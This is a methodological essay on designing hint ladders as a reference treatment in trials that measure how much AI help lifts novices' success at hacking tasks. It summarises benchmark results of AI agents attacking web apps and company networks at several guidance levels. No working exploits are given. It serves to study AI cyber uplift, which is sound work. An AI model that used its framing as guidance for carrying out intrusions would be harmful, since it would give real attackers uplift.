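The fourth hint, a link to the guideline, is less specific about where to look than the third, which names the variable. This does little harm on the platform, where players get the hints in order. But if a trial gave one arm only the third hint and another only the fourth, the arm with the fourth might well do worse, even though it was meant to be better informed.

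The sixth hint also stops short of a walkthrough, because it explains the fault but leaves the player to write the repair. The coach chooses a ladder according to the most serious fault in the player's latest code, so two people working on the same exercise can get different hints. That is good teaching, but a reference treatment must give everyone in the arm the same content. Gasiba and colleagues tried the platform on 15 people and asked how useful and enjoyable they found it, but their answers don't show what any one level contributed.

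In Thunder CTF, by contrast, the hint numbers follow the order of the exercise. Players page through the hints, and each explains the next thing to do, often with the command. Springer and Feng reproduce one hint, number 17 in its exercise, which gives a complete request to Google's servers except for placeholders for the player's own project and access token. The exercise seems to be one that they summarise in six steps, which would mean roughly three hints per step.

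A higher hint number in Thunder CTF therefore mostly means that the player is further along, not that the hint is more detailed. If a trial reported that AI was as good as the first nine hints, the AI might have brought people about halfway through the attack, or given them weaker help all the way to the end. To avoid this ambiguity, each stage needs its own ladder, and everyone in an arm should get the same level on every stage. In a class of 48, the 36 students who answered a survey rated Thunder CTF's hints 4.56 out of 5 for helpfulness, but Springer and Feng did not measure how many would have finished without them.

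Cybench has an earlier form of guidance, in which the AI agent answers a series of questions. For a login page protected by one-time passwords, the agent must say which file contains the account details, which file contains the flaw that lets someone bypass the password, which operator in `google2fa.php` is vulnerable, and what type of value gets past it. The last question asks for the flag. Zhang and colleagues wrote these subtasks mainly to give partial credit, but the questions also work as hints, because the third includes the file name that answers the second. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o got the second question wrong and still captured the flag.

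Guidance of this kind didn't reliably help 2024 models. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o rose from 12.5 to 17.5 per cent of tasks solved, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5 to 15 per cent, a difference of one task out of 40. The guided agents were also allowed up to five actions per question, instead of 15 for the whole task, so the results don't isolate the effect of the information.

### Why the levels are not equally spaced

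Hint levels numbered 0 to 4 don't necessarily add equal amounts of help. The best recent evidence for this comes from AI agents. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents at three levels of information, on 110 vulnerabilities in web applications and on eight simulated company networks. Each agent had three attempts at each target, and a target counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

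On the web tasks, level 0 gave the address of the application. Level 1 added the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and average success rose by 12.12 percentage points, from about 20 to 32 per cent. Level 2 added the type of vulnerability on each page, and success rose by only another 3.33 points. On the company networks, where the agent had to spread from one machine to others, level 1 added a map of the network, and average success didn't change. Level 2 added the specific weaknesses, and success rose by 13.42 points. Averaging the three attempts instead of taking the best gives much the same pattern.

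These results are for agents, and people given the same information might respond quite differently. But the likely reason for the pattern, which would apply to anyone, is that a hint helps when it supplies what the solver is missing and does little otherwise, however much information it contains. On the web tasks, agents failed mainly because they never found the vulnerable page, and the level 1 hint solved that problem. On the networks, 113 of the 156 machines were decoys, and a map shows where the machines are but not which ones are worth attacking.

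Although the average change with the map was zero, one agent gained about seven points, another lost about five, a third lost about two, and three stayed the same. GPT-5.5 solved fewer web tasks when it had the vulnerability types than when it had only the pages. Results varied a lot between attempts, so these losses could easily be chance, but a higher hint level might sometimes do worse than a lower one.

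Agents may fail even with the most detailed hints. *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 80 attacks that exploit the way parts of a network interact. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 12.5 per cent of them when it knew only the desired effect, and in only 48.8 per cent with step-by-step guidance, although security experts had checked that the attacks worked. ProtoArena numbers its levels in the opposite direction from Liu and colleagues' study. Its L1 gives the most guidance, with nearly complete instructions, while their level 1 gives a list of web pages or a map.

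A hint ladder can also fail to help at any level. *Sanzaru* (2026) describes a game in which three AI agents with different senses must work out how to communicate. The hints came in three versions, which expressed the same principles first abstractly, then as a description of what the team needed, and finally as a procedure with named roles. None of them improved GPT-5.6-Luna's success over no hint. The hints contained nothing about the particular puzzle, so the agents may have already understood the principles, or they may have been failing for some other reason.

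There is also some evidence from people, though it comes from programming. In *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024) watched 12 beginners solve Python exercises while thinking aloud. For each request, a GPT model wrote four hints: where to focus, what to do next, example code for a similar problem, and the exact code for the next step. In the 59 cases where experts had judged the hints appropriate, students needed the example code to correct their program in 35 and the exact code in five. Students who had already fixed the problem had no reason to open the exact code, so the lower number doesn't mean that exact code is worth little.

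The hint level students needed also depended on why they were stuck. When they had misread the problem or made a logic error, a sentence or two was often enough. When they didn't know the syntax or couldn't see the next step, they usually needed the example.

### Making "level 2" mean the same on every task

Hint writers should define each level before they write any hints. If a trial with six tasks reports that AI help was equal to level 2, the result is useful only if level 2 means roughly the same thing on all six. Liu and colleagues reasonably defined their levels separately for web applications and company networks, because the two require different knowledge. As a result, level 1 is the location of the weakness in one case and a map in the other, so an average over both would be hard to interpret.

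The definitions will not fit every task. A cryptography puzzle may depend entirely on noticing a flaw in the arithmetic, with no tool to name. Level 2 could name the technique instead, as it does for SQL injection, but here the name may be nearly the whole solution. If a level would be empty or would give away the solution, it is probably better to leave the task out than to invent a hint.

To check the hints against the definitions, two people who know the tasks can sort the hints into levels, with the labels removed and the order shuffled. Where they disagree, either the hint or the definition needs work. Xiao and colleagues had experts rate their hints in a similar way. They found that 99.67 per cent of the hints were at the intended level of detail, but only about 82 per cent were a suitable next step for the student. The four hints in a set also didn't always address the same problem.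 A hint can therefore be sorted into the right level and still be bad, so the raters should also check that all the hints for one decision concern that decision.

Even perfect agreement about what each level contains would not make a level equally helpful on every task. Most of the gain will probably come at level 2 on a task that depends on an idea, and at level 3 or 4 on a task that depends on awkward syntax. One could instead adjust the hints until level 2 raised completion by the same amount on every task, but this would take many testers. The adjustment would also hold only for people like them, because a hint that is decisive for a beginner may not help a professional at all. Fixing the content and measuring the effect seems more practical. Any calculation of an equivalent hint level then has to use the hint arms' completion rates, and shouldn't treat the level numbers as units of help.

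### Hints that don't help

A third of the students in Xiao and colleagues' study were frustrated because the vaguer hints repeated things they already knew. A trial can't avoid this entirely, since everyone in an arm gets the same text and some will already know what it says. But hint writers can make sure each level contains something a typical participant wouldn't know from the task description. For the port scan, "Examine the server carefully" would fail this test.

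Vague hints can also mislead. One student read advice to put a file "into a 2-D list" as describing the final answer, when it referred to the input, and didn't notice the mistake until the example code appeared. All three hints that led students into wrong actions were vague. Students spotted every bug in the example code and exact code. The lower levels of a ladder may therefore need more careful editing than the commands at the top.

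Participants may copy example commands without adapting them. One of the beginners copied a line of example code without noticing the comment about which column it assumed, and so introduced a new error. In a hacking task, a participant could similarly paste a command that still contains someone else's address. If level 3 includes an example, it should clearly mark the parts the participant has to change.

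A more serious problem is that hints may assume the task has only one solution. In one of Liu and colleagues' networks, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a server with Metasploit, a standard attack toolkit, but got in on another attempt by writing its own attack program. People also find unexpected routes. A participant halfway along one may abandon it after reading a hint that names a different tool, and could lose time.

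The writers can sometimes avoid this by naming only the weakness at level 2 and leaving the choice of program to level 3. They could also write a separate set of hints for each route, as the designers of the programming tutor Ask-Elle did, but then somebody has to decide which set each participant needs. For a trial, changing the task so that only the intended route works is usually simpler, but it makes the task less realistic. If a second route is common among real attackers, it would be better to choose another task.

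Finally, a walkthrough can reveal the flag. In the port-scanning stage the flag is the port number itself, so a screenshot of the finished scan would let participants answer without scanning. The text for level 4 avoids this by explaining how to read the output without showing any. Thunder CTF calculates a different flag for each player from the identity of the player's cloud project, so its hints can be exact without revealing the flag. For a port scan, the designers could open a different high port on each participant's server. Either all of these ports or none of them would have to be among the 1,000 that nmap checks by default, because otherwise level 3 would help some participants more than others.

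### Testing the ladder on new people

The person who writes the hints already knows the solution, so they can't judge whether the hints are clear. Other people tested the KYPO student designers' exercises twice. A week before a public open day, ten members of the university's security response team each played one exercise. The designers had estimated that an exercise would take 30 minutes on average, but six of the ten testers needed about 20 minutes longer, even though Švábenský and colleagues had tried to match each exercise to the tester's expertise. Visitors then played the exercises 41 times at the open day, and the designers could make changes afterwards.

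Hint writers could use the same two rounds. Security professionals are good at finding errors, unintended routes and commands that no longer work, but they will understand almost any hint. The second round therefore needs testers like the trial's future participants. In a trial of novices, some participants may never have used a command line, and similar testers will show whether level 4 has to explain where to type the command.

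Each tester should see only one level for a given task, because someone who has read the exact commands can't show how far a vaguer hint would have taken them. After reading the hint, the tester can say what they plan to do before they do it. If several testers at level 2 plan something the writer didn't foresee, the hint needs rewriting, even if they all solve the task. Testers should also point out anything in the hint they already knew.

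The number of testers can be fairly small. If a wording confuses one person in five, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten testers will stumble over it, and a 67 per cent chance with five. A test this small can reveal that nobody at level 4 finishes in time, which means the task is too long or the walkthrough is missing a step. It can't show that level 3 leads to more completions than level 2, because a difference of 20 percentage points could easily disappear by chance among ten people.

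Vykopal and colleagues advise instructors to keep backup hints ready and to add them during an exercise if students are still stuck. In a trial, adding hints partway through would give later participants more help than earlier ones at the same numbered level. The hint writers have to find the missing hints during testing, try the revised text on new people, and then leave it unchanged until the last participant has finished.

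## Deciding how and when participants get the hints

Researchers can deliver a finished ladder of hints in three main ways. In an assigned design, each arm gets one hint level as soon as the task opens. In an on-request design, participants start with no hints and can request the next one whenever they like. In an escalating design, the platform shows the next hint after a fixed time without progress.

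The choice of design changes what the completion rates mean, even if the hints are worded the same. The assigned design is probably the best of the three for placing AI on a scale of hints, although it least resembles how people use a chatbot.

### Assigned levels

If a trial randomly assigns novices to level 0, level 2 or the walkthrough, the difference in completion between any two arms estimates the effect of having the extra text from the start. Participants' skill, patience and pride don't influence which hints they get, so the groups should be similar. The estimate includes people who would have finished anyway, so it understates how much a hint helps someone who is stuck. But the AI arm includes such people too, so comparing it with the hint arms is still fair.

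A design that assigns each participant a hint level can't show which level any one person needed. If 30 per cent finish at level 1 and 50 per cent at level 2, the extra detail raised completion by 20 percentage points. Many of those who finished at level 2 would have managed with level 1, but the trial can't identify them.

The design also gives hints only at the start. An early hint may save someone two hours of wrong turns, or it may lead them to skip exploration that would have helped later. "Equal to level 2" therefore means equal to level 2 given at the start, and the same hint could help more or less after two hours of failure. Finally, every level needs its own arm, so the trial needs more participants.

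### Hints on request

An on-request arm matches AI access more closely, because people with a chatbot also decide whether to ask for help, when to ask and how much to ask for. It estimates the effect of having graded hints available.

This gives one completion rate for the whole ladder, but a scale needs one for each level. Sorting participants by the highest hint they opened would bring back the bias in the training logs. The result also depends on how sensibly people seek help, and research on tutoring software suggests that many do it badly.

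Some people avoid help. Razzaq and Heffernan, in *Hints*, summarise two earlier studies by Vincent Aleven and colleagues. In one, students often failed to ask for a hint even after several errors. In the other, 72 per cent of the student actions observed were unproductive help-seeking. Vykopal and colleagues also noticed that some students doing the Singapore homework tried to beat a task without opening any hints, although the hints might have saved them time.

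Other people rush to the answer. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 use a mathematics tutor over two class periods. Observers made 563 observations of 20 seconds each, using their peripheral vision so that pupils wouldn't notice. Some pupils were "gaming the system", which meant asking for hints rapidly until the tutor gave the answer, or entering guess after guess until it accepted one. Gaming took up only 3 per cent of the time, but 24 per cent of the pupils did it at least once.

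The eight pupils who gamed the tutor most scored 44 per cent on the final test, compared with 78 per cent for the 53 who never did. Much of that gap was already there on the first test, where the heavy gamers averaged 8 per cent and the others 49. Baker and colleagues therefore picked out the 24 non-gamers whose first scores were as low as the gamers', and they scored 68 per cent on the final test. The remaining gap of 24 points is large, but with only eight gamers it could be chance (p = 0.10), and the pupils may also have differed in motivation.

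Going straight to the last hint can be reasonable, even when the goal is to learn. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) point out that clicking through the hints may be the easiest way for a student to get a worked example they need. In a hacking trial, it is often sensible because participants are there to finish the attack. If the full solution is four clicks away, they have little reason to stop at the second.

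An on-request arm can therefore end up close to a walkthrough arm if most participants rush through the hints, or close to a control arm if most hold back from asking. In either case, researchers would learn little about the hints in between.

One compromise is to randomise the highest hint level that participants can open. One arm could open hints up to level 1, another up to level 3, and another all levels. Participants would still choose when to ask for help, as they do with AI. Each arm's completion rate would then measure how often participants complete the task with access to hints up to a known level. But if most participants never opened a hint, the arms would be hard to tell apart, as with a walkthrough that few people open.

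### Whether giving hints unasked does harm

Giving everyone a hint from the start goes against a common view in teaching that help given too early stops people from learning. Koedinger and Aleven used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much a tutor should tell students and how much it should let them work out. Researchers still study this problem in tutoring software. Maniktala (2022), writing about a tutor for propositional logic, notes that well-used hints can improve students' performance but that students may not seek help optimally.

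Razzaq and Heffernan directly compared hints that pupils requested by clicking a button with hints that appeared whenever pupils made an error. They had 72 eighth-grade pupils work on two algebra topics during one class period, with four problems in each topic. Each pupil received one kind of hint delivery on the first topic and the other kind on the second. Every problem came with three to five hints, the last of which gave the answer. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to four groups that varied the order of the topics and of the two kinds of delivery, so that neither practice nor an easy topic would favour one kind.

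Pupils took the same short test before and after each topic. Their scores rose by 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and by 4.1 points with automatic hints. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.74, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large. The advantage came from pupils who asked for many hints, and there was no significant difference between the two kinds of delivery for those who asked for few.

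This is decent evidence that delivering the same hints differently can change their effects, but weak evidence against assigned levels. The pupils had used hints on request all year, and Razzaq and Heffernan suspect that the automatic ones confused them. The automatic hints also interrupted pupils after every mistake, whereas an assigned hint sits beside the task description from the start. And the experiment measured what pupils had learned once the help was gone, but a pupil could easily solve more problems with automatic hints and remember less afterwards.

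Most of the assistance dilemma doesn't apply to a trial that measures what people can do while they have help. Its designers need to know how many people finish with each amount of help, not which amount teaches best.

### Escalating hints

Psychologists have long used escalating help to test children. In graduated prompting, a child who can't solve a problem alone gets a fixed series of prompts, and the tester records how much help the child needed. Two children who both fail an ordinary test may differ a great deal in how much help they need to reach the answer. *Dynamic assessment* (Campione and Brown, 1985) presented early data on this kind of testing.

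An escalating arm in a hacking trial would score each participant in a similar way, by the hint level on the screen when they finished. This design is appealing because it covers the whole ladder with few people and gives results that are easy to understand, such as "half of novices needed level 3."

However, graduated prompting keeps the prompts constant in order to measure the child. A trial of AI help has to measure the help, so it needs comparable people with and without it. Researchers also use a comparison group when they want to know whether graduated prompts improve children's performance. Touw, Vogelaar and colleagues, in *Progression and individual differences in children’s series completion after dynamic testing*, compared children who had received computerised training with graduated prompts to children who had not.

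The main problem with releasing hints on a timer is that the level recorded for each person is often higher than the level they needed. If the platform shows level 1 after 30 minutes and level 2 after 60, and 15 of 100 participants finish between minutes 60 and 90, crediting level 2 with all 15 successes would be wrong. Some of these people were about to finish anyway, and others were still working through the level 1 hint. A slower schedule would record lower levels for the same people.

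Subtracting the control arm's successes doesn't solve this. If 10 of 100 controls also finish between minutes 60 and 90, the difference of 5 people isn't the effect of level 2. The level 1 hint has already helped some participants in the escalating arm finish by minute 60, so those still working are probably weaker than the controls still working then.

Researchers could fix the problem by randomising the wait. Of the people still stuck at minute 60, half would get level 2 at once and half would wait until minute 90. The difference between the halves over those 30 minutes would be the effect of level 2 on people who had already spent an hour on the task and seen level 1. That effect would apply to a narrower group than the AI arm, which includes everyone from the start.

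The platform also needs a rule for deciding when a participant is stuck. In their study of adaptive training on KYPO, Vykopal and colleagues warn that the software can't easily distinguish a student who is thinking from one who has stopped working for a while. If the rule is "no correct flag for 30 minutes", a participant who is one command away from success will get the next hint, and so will one who has taken a break. If typing commands counts as progress, a participant who keeps trying useless commands may never get a hint.

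Escalation is therefore better suited to the testing stage. A few dozen testers would be enough to show roughly the hint level at which people begin to complete the task, and this would help the researchers choose which levels to include as arms in the main trial.

### When the platform chooses the level

In KYPO's adaptive training, the easier variants of a task were the original task with hints or a solution added, so the system in effect assigned hint levels, though not at random.

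One of the two exercises, *Junior Hacker*, had five stages on topics such as port scanning and cracking the password of a zip file. Each stage came in three variants: the plain task, the task with one or more hints, and the task with hints and a step-by-step solution. The software estimated the student's performance as a score from 0 to 1. A score above two-thirds led to the plain task, and a score of one-third or less led to the solution. The software did not notify students that it was adapting the exercise to them.

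At the port-scanning stage, 23 of the 65 students got the plain task, 16 got hints and 26 got the solution, mainly because they had rated their skill at finding open ports as low or non-existent. At the last stage, 44 got the plain task and only two got the solution. All 65 students finished the exercise.

Everyone finished, so comparing completion rates across the variants would make hints and solutions look useless, although the solutions may have helped many of the 26 students who got one for port scanning to finish. An adaptive system gives more help to people who need more, and the better it does this, the less their completion rates differ from everyone else's. Vykopal and colleagues believe that many students would not have finished ordinary training, but they had no randomly chosen group doing the plain tasks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

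Comparing students just above a cut-off with those just below it works poorly here, even though the two groups should be nearly alike except for the help they got. There are only 65 students, and the score takes only a few values because it is built from yes-or-no items. Researchers can avoid these problems by assigning hint levels without regard to participants' skill. They can still use skill data to balance the arms or to report results for novices separately.

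Completion rates for the other exercise, *Knowledge Base*, suggest how much the setting matters. Under supervision, 18 of 21 participants finished it. When Vykopal and colleagues opened it for two months to anyone interested, with no instructor, only 15 of 28 did. The supervised group were finalists in a national competition, so the gap can't all be due to supervision. But one person working alone said they had only started the exercise to see what it was about, and another said they had been interrupted. A trial should run supervised sessions, because otherwise it will record many failures that have nothing to do with the hints.

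KYPO's ordinary hint system has also changed over time. Urban's bachelor's thesis at Masaryk University, *Providing Feedback in Cybersecurity Games* (2021), examined the flaws of the system then in use, evaluated several improvements and implemented the most promising one. A trial that runs for months on a platform under active development should keep the same software version and hint text throughout, because moving a hint button or adding a reminder halfway through would change how many people read the hints.

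### Penalties, payment and time

Many platforms lower a user's score for taking help. On ASSISTments, the online mathematics service that grew out of the system Razzaq and Heffernan used, a hint takes 33 per cent off the score for a problem and a full explanation reduces it to zero, according to the help page *Student Supports*. This makes sense for teachers, who want the score to reflect what the student can do alone.

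In a trial, penalties for taking hints would bias the comparison unless AI replies carried an equal penalty, and it is hard to define an equal one. If participants lose points for hints but not for using the chatbot, they will use the chatbot more, and some of its apparent advantage will come from the penalty on hints. KYPO players avoided solutions even when the points hardly mattered. The simplest rule is to have no penalty for any kind of help and to pay participants in every arm the same bonus for finishing.

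If participants in an on-request arm need to be slowed down, a short wait before the next hint is better than a penalty, since it doesn't make asking for help feel like losing. Some tutoring programs already delay the final hint for this reason. But the wait also puts these participants at a disadvantage compared with those in the AI arm, so it should be short and the researchers should report it.

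The time limit should be the same in every arm, and the clock should start when the task opens. Time spent reading a long walkthrough should count toward the limit, because people with AI also spend time writing prompts and reading answers, and that time is part of using the help. The researchers can use testing to choose a limit that gives most testers with the walkthrough enough time to finish.

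### The same internet and the same preparation

Every hint arm should have the same internet access as the internet-only control, with AI models blocked. If someone has published a solution to the task, a participant at level 1 can find it and get as much help as one at level 4. Blocking known solutions and logging the pages participants visit would prevent or detect most such cases. The AI arm needs the same internet access, because otherwise the trial compares AI alone with hints plus the internet. An AI tool with web search may also reach pages that the researchers blocked in participants' browsers.

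Trials often teach the AI arm how to write prompts, in addition to the platform introduction that every arm gets. That is reasonable, but the hint arms should then spend the same time practising with hints on an unrelated task. Razzaq and Heffernan's pupils may have done worse with automatic hints partly because they weren't used to them, even though the experiment compared only two versions of a button. The gap in familiarity will be far larger for participants who have used chatbots daily for years but have never seen a hint ladder.

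The practice task must not teach a technique that appears in the trial. If the AI arm practises by asking about SQL injection and the hint arm practises on passwords, only the AI arm has been taught how to attack the trial's web shop.

### Making sure people see the hint

In an assigned design, the hint can appear under the task description and stay there. This is better than a button because every participant gets the hint without having to open it, including those who would have been too proud to ask. A ten-page walkthrough is probably too long to display this way and needs its own window, and the platform should record when participants open it and which pages they reach.

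Participants may open a hint without reading it. The platform could ask one easy question before they start the task, such as which program the hint recommends. Answering makes people look at the text and may also help them remember it, so the other arms should get a similar question about the task description. Participants who answer wrongly should see the hint again and then carry on, because removing them from the trial would leave that arm with a larger share of careful readers than the others.

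After the Singapore study, Vykopal and colleagues recommended that platforms offer a hint once a student has spent some time on a task. If an on-request arm did this, fewer participants would forget that hints exist. However, the offer would also move the design towards escalation, and the AI arm would need an equivalent reminder that the chatbot is there.

### Counting people in the arm they were assigned to

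Some participants will ignore the hint whatever the researchers do. The main analysis should still count them in the arm they were randomly assigned to, a rule medical researchers call intention to treat.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people in a hint arm can open a hint by clicking a button. Twenty finish without opening it, ten give up without opening it, and 70 open it, of whom 35 finish. In a control arm of 100, 40 finish. Access to the hint therefore raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points, from 40 to 55 per cent. If the researchers dropped the 30 people who never opened the hint, the hint arm's rate would fall to 50 per cent and the benefit would shrink to 10 points, because most of the people they dropped had finished without help. If most of the people who never opened the hint had instead given up early, dropping them would overstate the benefit.

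Researchers can also estimate the effect on the people who opened the hint, without comparing them with anyone who chose differently. They divide the 15 points by the 70 per cent who opened it, which gives about 21 points. This is valid if nobody in the control arm could get the hint and if an unopened hint has no effect. The second condition is a little doubtful, since knowing that help is available may keep someone going for another hour. Researchers should report the 21 points as a secondary result beside the 15.

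The AI arm likewise needs to keep people who never message the chatbot and people who stop asking after a refusal. Comparing only the active AI users with everyone in a hint arm would bias the result towards the AI if keen people used it more, and against the AI if only people who were stuck used it.

Razzaq and Heffernan analysed only the 61 of their 72 pupils who completed both kinds of delivery. Excluding the rest is less of a problem in their design because each pupil serves as their own comparison, but the result then applies only to pupils who completed both topics. A hacking trial can't exclude participants who don't finish, because completion is the outcome it measures.

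### Showing that people carried out the attack

A participant who pastes a command from the walkthrough into the terminal has carried out a step of the attack, unlike one who pastes a flag into the answer box. Researchers need to distinguish the two in every arm, because participants can also get flags from friends and websites.

Besides giving each participant a different flag, the designers can leave out of the walkthrough every value the attack is supposed to produce. For example, they can write "use the password you found in the previous step" without printing the password, so that anyone who skipped that step gets stuck.

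Training platforms can check more than the answer. Vykopal and colleagues, describing such platforms in general, mention checks on whether a student has produced the expected network traffic or changed the system's state as required. In the web shop example, the task could be to log in with the administrator's stolen account and change the price of one product to a number that the platform gives each participant. The server can verify the price, whichever tools the participant used.

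Requiring particular commands would be a worse test. Someone who broke in by another route would fail it, while typing the right command against the wrong machine might be enough to pass. KYPO's adaptive system uses expected commands to assess how a student is doing, which is fine for choosing the next task.

Command logs are more useful for settling doubtful cases. KYPO's logs record the time, machine and folder for each command, so a reviewer can see whether a flag followed from the work before it. The 86 students in the supervised sessions together typed more than 8,000 commands, so reviewers would need software to pick out suspicious cases, such as a flag with no commands before it. Wrong answers are also worth checking. In Singapore, Vykopal and colleagues found eight cases in which a student had entered the correct flag for a different task, including two in which the student hadn't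 yet unlocked that task.

None of these checks shows that a participant understood the attack. In ordinary coursework, flags are a fair guide to understanding. Vykopal and colleagues cite a study by Chothia and Novakovic in which students' success at getting flags correlated highly with their marks for written work on the same challenges. That correlation may well not hold when participants have a walkthrough, because a careful novice can follow instructions to the end and learn very little.

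Whether this matters depends on what the officials fear. If they fear a novice who attacks with the AI open in another window, finishing with help is the right outcome to measure. If they fear people acquiring a lasting skill, the trial should give every arm a second, similar target some days later, with no hints and no AI. The assistance dilemma would matter again on that second target. The walkthrough arm should have the highest completion rate on the first target, but it could have a lower rate on the second than an arm whose participants had to work out more for themselves.

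## Expressing the effect of AI as an equivalent hint level

The equivalent hint level is the level at which people with hints would finish as often as people with AI. To find it, researchers plot each hint arm's completion rate against its level, join the points with straight lines, and see where the line reaches the AI arm's rate. If p(h) is the completion rate at hint level h, and p(AI) is the rate in the AI arm, the equivalent level is the value h∗ that satisfies

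p(h∗) = p(AI)

The same definition works for other outcomes, such as how long people take or which stages they complete. Each outcome has its own curve, so the equivalent hint level can differ between outcomes.

### Relative potency

Pharmacologists have long used this kind of matching. Equal weights of two batches of a hormone can differ in biological activity, so pharmacologists test a new batch beside a standard preparation and find how much of the standard has the same effect. If 1 milligram of the new batch has the same effect as 2 milligrams of the standard, the new batch has a relative potency of 2. The international units on vitamin labels also measure biological effect instead of weight.

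A single potency figure makes sense only if the new preparation acts like a stronger or weaker dose of the standard. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Confidence intervals in general regression models that utilize uncertain prior information* (2020) says there must be a fixed number λ such that any dose d of compound A has the same chance of producing the response as a dose λd of compound B. If λ is 2, 1 milligram of A matches 2 of B, and 10 milligrams of A match 20 of B. Statisticians call this condition parallelism because the two curves, plotted against the logarithm of the dose, have the same shape and differ only by a sideways shift.

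Suppose instead that drug A helps at most 60 per cent of patients, however much they take, while drug B helps 90 per cent at high doses. A low dose of A may match some low dose of B, but no dose of A matches a high dose of B. The potency ratio then depends on the response level used to calculate it. This seems to be the usual situation. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, treat a constant ratio as a special case, and *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy reveals Hand model* calls it "central but rare". *Data-Driven Method to Estimate Nonlinear Chemical Equivalence* also suggests that unequal slopes are more likely, and concludes that a simple conversion between two chemicals must refer to a specific concentration.

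Some laboratories calculate a potency only after checking for parallelism. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, which concerns a cancer drug, statisticians first tested whether the curves for a sample and the standard had similar ceilings, ranges and slopes. *Testing S. sonnei GMMA with and without Aluminium Salt-Based Adjuvants*, a vaccine study in mice, made no comparison unless the lines were parallel and straight.

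A hacking trial can't run this check directly, because the AI arm usually has only one "dose", access to the model, and so gives a single point rather than a curve. Hint levels also have no unit, so "twice level 2" is meaningless. The trial can therefore match AI to a hint level but can't establish a constant potency.

It can still test what the condition would imply. If AI acts like a hint of a certain strength, it should match about the same hint level at every stage of the attack, whether researchers measure completion or speed. If it matches level 3 at one stage and level 1 at another, no single level describes its effect.

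Economists have made a similar comparison with people. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) compares a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash grants of randomly varied size. It fits a straight line to the effects of the different grants to estimate the effect of a grant that cost the same as the programme. The programme led to about 19 per cent lower consumption than such a grant. The study matches the two treatments on cost and compares their outcomes, whereas a hint trial finds the hint level that produces the same outcome as AI help. Both methods require randomly assigning people to several different amounts of a reference treatment.

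### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A trial assigns 360 novices to six arms of 60, gives everyone eight hours on the same task, and gets these results:

| Arm | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (no hint) | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| Level 1 (goal and place) | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| Level 2 (tool or technique) | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| Level 3 (how to use it here) | 39 of 60 | 65% |
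| Level 4 (walkthrough) | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| AI | 30 of 60 | 50% |

AI raised completion by 30 percentage points over no hint. Its 50 per cent lies between the rates at levels 2 and 3, a quarter of the way up:

h∗ = 2 + (0.50 − 0.45) / (0.65 − 0.45) = 2.25

The straight line between the two levels is a guess, since nobody got a hint halfway between them. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, consider the same problem in drug and toxicity studies, where researchers want to find the dose at which a given share of subjects responds. They argue that with only a few doses and small samples, the shape of the curve between doses is largely speculative, and a straight line is arguably the safest choice.

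### What the decimal means

The hint levels are ordered, but the steps between them needn't be equal, so 2.25 doesn't necessarily mean a hint slightly more detailed than level 2. If the hint writers had inserted another level between 2 and 3, the walkthrough would be level 5 and the AI's number would probably change too, even though the AI was the same.

The decimal in level 2.25 has one exact meaning. If three-quarters of a group got level 2 and one quarter got level 3, the expected completion rate would be 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 65 = 50 per cent, the same as with AI. Because this describes a mixture of people, it holds whatever the spacing between levels, and nobody has to write a hint at level 2.25.

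Most readers don't need the mixture, because "between levels 2 and 3" is nearly as informative. The result would also still fall between the same two levels if someone renumbered the levels as 0, 1, 2, 10 and 50. The decimal is useful mainly for calculating the uncertainty and seeing whether the AI's result was close to one of the two levels.

### How uncertain the level is

With 60 people per arm, every completion rate in the table could easily be several points off. The delta method, a standard approximation, converts the uncertainty in the rates into uncertainty in the level. Let D be the rise from level 2 to level 3, which is 0.20, and let f be how far up that rise the AI lies, which is 0.25. Then

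variance of h∗ ≈ [V(AI) + (1 − f)² V(2) + f² V(3)] / D²

Each V is the variance of one arm's completion rate, p(1 − p)/60. The part in square brackets comes to 0.0067. Its square root is 0.082, so the height of the AI's result relative to the line has a standard error of 8.2 percentage points. The line rises 20 points per level, so the standard error of the level is 8.2 divided by 20, or 0.41. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent interval from about 1.4 to 3.1.

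About 62 per cent of the variance comes from the AI arm. A trial of AI help has to estimate the target response as well as the curve. Oron and Flournoy's methods don't have this source of error, because they estimate the dose that produces a chosen response, such as 50 per cent.

The interval from 1.4 to 3.1 is only rough, because it extends past both ends of the segment used to calculate it. The formula uses a slope of 20 points per level throughout, but the line rises by only 15 points between levels 1 and 2. It also leaves out the level 1 arm, although the lower end of the interval depends on how many people finished there. Finally, the formula relies on D being safely above zero. If the true rates were exactly those in the table, level 3 would do no better than level 2 in about one in 80 repeats of the trial, and the formula would then fail.

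The same approximation can produce intervals that include impossible negative levels. If 25 per cent of the AI arm had finished, the equivalent level would be 0.5, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.8. Toxicologists have the same problem with low doses. In practice they cut such intervals off at zero, according to *bmd*, which describes software for estimating the dose that causes a small, specified change in risk.

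A bootstrap avoids these problems by using the whole curve. It simulates repeats of the trial from the data:

1. From the 60 results in each arm, draw 60 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Calculate the six new completion rates.
3. If a higher hint level now has a lower rate than the level below it, average the two.
4. Find where the AI arm's new rate meets the new hint curve, and record "below 0" or "above 4" if it doesn't meet it.
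5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

If people attempt several tasks, the bootstrap should resample people, keeping each person's results together, because someone who solves one task is more likely to solve another.

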